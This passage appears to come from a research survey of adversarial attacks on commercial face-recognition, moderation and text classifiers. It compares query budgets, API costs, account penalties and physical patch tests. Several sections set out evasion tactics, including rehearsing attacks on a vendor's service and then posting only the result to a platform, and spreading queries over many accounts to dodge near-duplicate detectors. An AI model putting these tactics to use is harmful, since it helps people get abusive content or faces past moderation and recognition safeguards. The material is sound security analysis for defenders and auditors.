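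OCR also has weaknesses. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes an attack that adds small marks, like accents, to letters. People can still read the text, but the marks mislead OCR and models that read text from images. Wang and colleagues warn that rendering text as an image preserves the shapes of altered Chinese characters but gives a model new ways to misread them.

Ordinary OCR doesn't solve the layout problem either, because it usually reads line by line. In Rusert's test, classifiers that received vertical text through OCR labeled 36% to 49% of the reviews correctly, still worse than always choosing the more common label.

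Yang and colleagues say that developers could retrain the older classifiers on examples of the typographic attack, but that instructions warning a language model about it worked unreliably. They recommend building knowledge of such layouts into the model itself. All thirteen systems in their main test received text, so the results don't show how well a model would do with a screenshot. Neither cleaning the text nor rendering it as an image would help against many of the EvoHarmBench rewrites, because neither step changes a metaphor.

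## Which threat models fit real attackers and real services

Laboratory query attacks are usually allowed 10,000 queries per image. A paying customer of Azure, Rekognition or Face++ can send that many within about an hour, and on Azure they would cost about $20. Attacking a social network or a bank that uses the same service is much harder, because the attacker doesn't see the service's scores and may lose their account after a few rejected attempts.

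### The time and cost of 10,000 queries

Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists limits of 20 calls a minute on the free tier and 10 a second on the standard paid tier. Each altered photograph needs two calls, one to find the face and one to compare it, and Microsoft's *Face API pricing* counts each call as a transaction. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives limits of 25 to 100 calls a second for Rekognition's image functions, depending on the region, and about 3 a second for Face++. The Face++ figure is less reliable because the paper took it from a software company's blog. The table assumes that Rekognition's face comparison has the same limit as its face detection.

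| Service | Calls for 10,000 comparisons | Limit | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, free | 20,000 | 20 a minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Azure, paid | 20,000 | 10 a second | 33 minutes |
| Rekognition | 10,000 | 25–100 a second | 2–7 minutes |
| Face++ | 10,000 | about 3 a second | 56 minutes |

Many attacks would take longer because they need each answer before they can choose the next query. If each answer took half a second, 10,000 queries would take 83 minutes, however high the rate limit.

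SpotSaaS's *Azure Face API In-depth Pricing Details* lists 30,000 free calls a month and a starting price of $1, while TrustRadius' *Azure Face API* lists $0.40 to $0.80 per 1,000 calls for large customers. If the $1 is also per 1,000 calls, 10,000 comparisons cost $20, or nothing if the attacker spends 17 hours on the free tier. At the same price per call, they would cost $10 on Rekognition or Face++. Even the original Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take less than three days on Azure's paid tier and cost roughly $2,000.

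### A customer's account and a platform's users

Researchers ran most of the commercial tests in this literature through their own accounts, where they could choose both photographs, see the score and set the threshold. Moderation vendors also have little reason to penalize customers for submitting material the service rejects, since customers buy it to screen for abuse and pornography.

A user of a platform that runs the same model controls only their own upload and sees only the decision, which may combine the model's score with other signals. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most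 useful. The outcome depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected it. The paper calls such systems "invisible" because attackers may get no usable feedback and may not know that a model analysed what they did.

As with TextBugger, an attacker can get around some of this by running the query attack through an account with the platform's vendor and posting only the result to the platform. The attacker has to know which vendor and model version the platform uses and guess its threshold. For faces, they also need a photograph similar to the one the platform has stored. Against the platform, this is a transfer attack with the best possible surrogate. The published tests on vendors' services don't include posting the result to a platform, so they don't show how often such inputs would still work after the platform applies its own processing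 and rules.

Human reviewers are a particular problem for attacks that stop as soon as the decision changes. A security company that worked with Apruzzese and colleagues has experts check web pages when its phishing detector is uncertain, and there were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022. Label-only attacks on images end at the decision boundary, and TextBugger stops once the label changes, so a platform that reviewed uncertain cases would send many of their results to a person, who would recognize a misspelled insult at once. A search engine that indexes millions of faces can't check them by hand, so human review matters much less to someone hiding from a photo search.

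### How many queries outsiders get

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. Among other things, they asked how many queries respondents' models accepted. The table compares the answers with the fewest queries that each of eleven published black-box attacks needed.

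| Queries | Respondents whose model allows this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100–1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000–100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few systems allow as many queries as most of the attacks need. Between 17% and 24% of respondents had a model that would allow 10,000 queries, the usual laboratory budget, depending on how many systems in the 1,000–100,000 group allow that many. Another 7.4% of the whole sample let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, so attackers can use only transfer attacks.

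The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and the respondents worked in many fields, including healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry. Face recognition and moderation services may differ considerably from the average across these respondents. An attacker can also have unlimited queries without an online service that allows them. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody can count the queries.

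### The cost of a rejected input

Most studies count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that look for forbidden material, because a platform may punish a user for each input it rejects. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

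where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags as bad, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. In non-targeted tests of five label-only attacks on ImageNet, between 50% and 84% of the queries still received the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. On a real platform, those would be the flagged ones.

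Their improvement is to a step that many of these attacks repeat. The attacker has a heavily altered picture that passes, and searches along the line back to the original for the point where the classifier starts to flag it. Suppose the attacker has to locate that point to within a thousandth of the line's length.

- Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, and the classifier flags about half of them.
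- Moving from the passing picture towards the original in steps of a thousandth takes up to 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last one.
- Moving in coarse steps first and then in fine ones takes at most about 63 queries, of which the classifier flags two.

Debenedetti and colleagues added the step-by-step search to RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value, and tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. They used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled unsafe. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps, which is visible, and the detector flagged 172 of those queries. The new version needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. The new version is therefore better for the attacker whenever having a query flagged is at least as bad as having to make an extra query.

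The detector imposed no penalties, so the researchers estimated them from Meta's published rules in 2023. Seven violations led to a one-day ban on posting and ten to a 30-day ban. To get a single picture through, an attacker who abandoned each account after seven violations would need 25 accounts with the original attack and 12 with the new one. An attacker willing to wait out the one-day bans would need fewer.

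The same method helped HopSkipJump less when the researchers measured the total change to the picture. On ImageNet, it avoided about 340 flagged queries but required more than a million additional accepted ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an accepted one. Debenedetti and colleagues put the real ratio for social networks at between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether the method is worthwhile there.

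Penalties also affect attacks on text classifiers. TextBugger needs about 43 queries for a 32-word text. If a platform flagged all except the last version of an abusive comment of that length, the 42 violations would use up six accounts under Meta's rules. The attack would also lack the scores it depends on. An attacker using the typographic attack of June 2026, which takes at most three attempts, would rarely lose even one account.

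An attacker who tests inputs on the vendor's service avoids the platform's penalties, because the platform receives only the final input. Penalties for flagged queries are therefore a strong obstacle mainly on platforms that have built their own classifier or heavily modified a purchased one. Training a surrogate on such a platform's answers doesn't avoid the penalties, since the attacker has to submit examples that get flagged to learn where the decision boundary lies.

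### Detecting repeated similar queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries it receives. In a query attack, the attacker sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users seldom do. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two detectors, from 2020 and 2022, that monitor the sequence for this reason. Such a detector can reject a query or suspend an account even if the classifier labels every picture harmless.

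Their own attack doesn't try to avoid this kind of detection and would probably be easier to catch than the original RayS. It gets fewer queries flagged by sending more in total, and most of the additional ones differ from the previous query by one small step. Punishing violations and looking for near-duplicates together would therefore restrict the attacker more than either measure alone.

Attackers may be able to evade the detector by spreading queries over many accounts, which helps if it compares only queries from the same account. They can also make successive pictures differ more. If the service visibly rejects near-duplicates, they can increase the differences until the rejections stop. However, larger differences make the search less precise, so the attack needs more queries or ends with a more visible change. Attackers who use a transfer attack or need only two or three attempts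 don't need these workarounds.

It is unclear how many services look for near-duplicate queries. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the commercial services in earlier label-only tests didn't appear to monitor queries even for inappropriate content.

### What incident records show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients, and found none. They also looked at the 9,000 pages from the phishing detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and in a small subset they found tricks that attackers have known for decades and still work.

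This evidence comes from one company in one month and concerns phishing rather than faces or comments. The selection also makes sophisticated attacks harder to find, because the company's experts saw pages that the detector was unsure about, while it would confidently label a highly successful adversarial page "harmless" and never send it to them. Incident reports have a similar gap, since a moderation error doesn't reveal how someone produced the text. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

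They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a hidden phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. An attack that uses few queries can therefore still take a lot of human work, which studies rarely measure. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three stated a cost in dollars, and none included people's time. Language models have since made some of this work easier, as in EvoHarmBench, where they devised the rewriting strategies.

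MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists cases described as real. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews these cases along with well-known papers on "practical" attacks. It argues that in some cases, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to do so. The paper also argues that ordinary system design could have reduced the risk.

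The first objection applies both to the face comparison tests that researchers ran in their own developer accounts and to the attacks on sentiment classifiers. A competitor who posts a damaging review wants readers and automatic summaries to treat it as negative, so getting a classifier to label it positive would defeat the purpose. Review manipulators need to get past systems that detect fake reviews, and the sentiment tests didn't attack one. The tests are still useful evidence about how easily text classifiers fail.

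### What practitioners worry about

For *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked people in industry to compare attacks that make tiny changes to pixel values with attacks that make changes people can usually see, such as stickers, coloured light or altered colours. Of the respondents, 78% thought the visible attacks were more harmful, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All respondents named cheap equipment as a main factor in how threatening an attack is, and over 90% named simple equipment and the ability to produce many attacks quickly.

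Half of the respondents, mostly engineers, said that customers had already reported visible attacks. This is one of the few indications that such attacks occur outside research, but it is second-hand and gives no details of any case.

The sample was small, and its size is uncertain. Cao and colleagues say they recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, but their table of respondents adds up to 50. The percentages fit 50 better, because 78% and 98% of 40 aren't whole numbers of people. Most respondents were algorithm or testing engineers. One of the survey's options was the researchers' own visible attack, presented with a description of how well it performed. The answers are only opinions about danger, but they agree with what Apruzzese and colleagues found in the phishing data.

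They also suggest that the usual perturbation budget is the wrong constraint for some attackers. At an unattended door camera, for example, nobody is there to notice a strange pattern on a face.

### When the attacker faces a camera

An attacker in front of a camera can change only what the camera sees, and testing thousands of patterns this way is impractical. Presenting 10,000 patterns at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. Many login systems also check whether the camera is seeing a live person. Microsoft offered this service for $15 per 1,000 checks, according to quentinm13 (2024), a Microsoft employee at the time. A realistic attacker would therefore design the pattern on a surrogate model and try it on the camera only a few times.

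Few published tests are physical, non-targeted and black-box at the same time. Tong and colleagues only drew their patterned glasses onto image files. Cao and colleagues used a real camera and only yes-or-no answers, but their goal was impersonation. They held up a printed photograph of the victim under coloured light, so that the check for fake faces would accept it. In the best arrangement, this fooled their laboratory model 96% of the time. When they sent 500 photographs to two commercial systems, the rates were 10.6% and 3.2%. Part of this gap arose because the researchers chose the colours at random for the commercial systems. But those systems also had additional requirements, such as a view of the area around the face, which can reveal the edge of the paper.

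Kaznacheev and colleagues come closest to a physical dodging test. They designed a single greyscale forehead patch to work for anybody. Their program starts with a blank patch, tries adding each of 32 random blurred spots, keeps the one that most lowers the similarity between two photographs of the same person, and repeats. It needs 10,000 to 20,000 queries, all to ArcFace, which it treats as a black box that returns scores. The researchers then tested the patch on FaceNet, which the program had never queried. The table shows how often LFW photographs dodged recognition when the researchers added a patch digitally.

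| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimized patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The optimization made a large difference on ArcFace but a much smaller one on FaceNet, where covering the forehead with another person's succeeded without optimization in two-thirds of cases. The high success rate on FaceNet is therefore weak evidence that the optimized pattern itself transfers.

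In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace ranked someone else as more similar in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. The researchers give no rate for the same people without a patch. Counting single frames also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because a surveillance system that combines frames might well identify the wearer. If ArcFace is wrong in 65% of frames, a one-minute video at 25 frames a second still contains about 525 frames in which the right person is the best match. The test used public networks, so it doesn't show whether the patch would work against a commercial service.

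### Four attackers and the tests that fit them

The most permissive laboratory setting gives the attacker full scores and thousands of queries. It fits an auditor, who may be someone testing a system with permission or a customer who wants to know how it fails before relying on it. An auditor should use the strongest attack available, because a system that resists it will probably resist weaker ones too. But a high success rate in such a test doesn't mean that an ordinary user could do the same, so an audit should also include attacks with one or a few attempts and no scores.

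The other three attackers have less access, but they don't all face the same obstacles. The table describes the typical case, and any of these attackers might do better by practicing on a vendor's service first.

| Attacker | What counts as success | What they can change | Feedback from the target | Attempts | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person avoiding a photo search | The search doesn't find them | Pixels of their own uploads, within what they are willing to post | None | One per photograph | Transfer attack through a realistic front end, compared with other photographs of the same person |
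| Abusive poster | The post stays up and the victim understands it | Spelling, wording and layout | Posted or blocked, sometimes a warning | A few per account | Label-only attack with a small limit on rejected posts, checked by human readers |
| Review manipulator | Many fake reviews stay up and convince readers | Wording, but the text has to look natural | Whether a review appears, perhaps after a delay | A few per account, over many accounts | Transfer or rehearsed attack on a fake-review detector, with readers judging whether the text is convincing |
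| Auditor | Any repeatable error that matters to users | Whatever the agreed test allows | Scores, and often the threshold | Thousands | Score-based query attack, reported beside attacks with few attempts and no scores |
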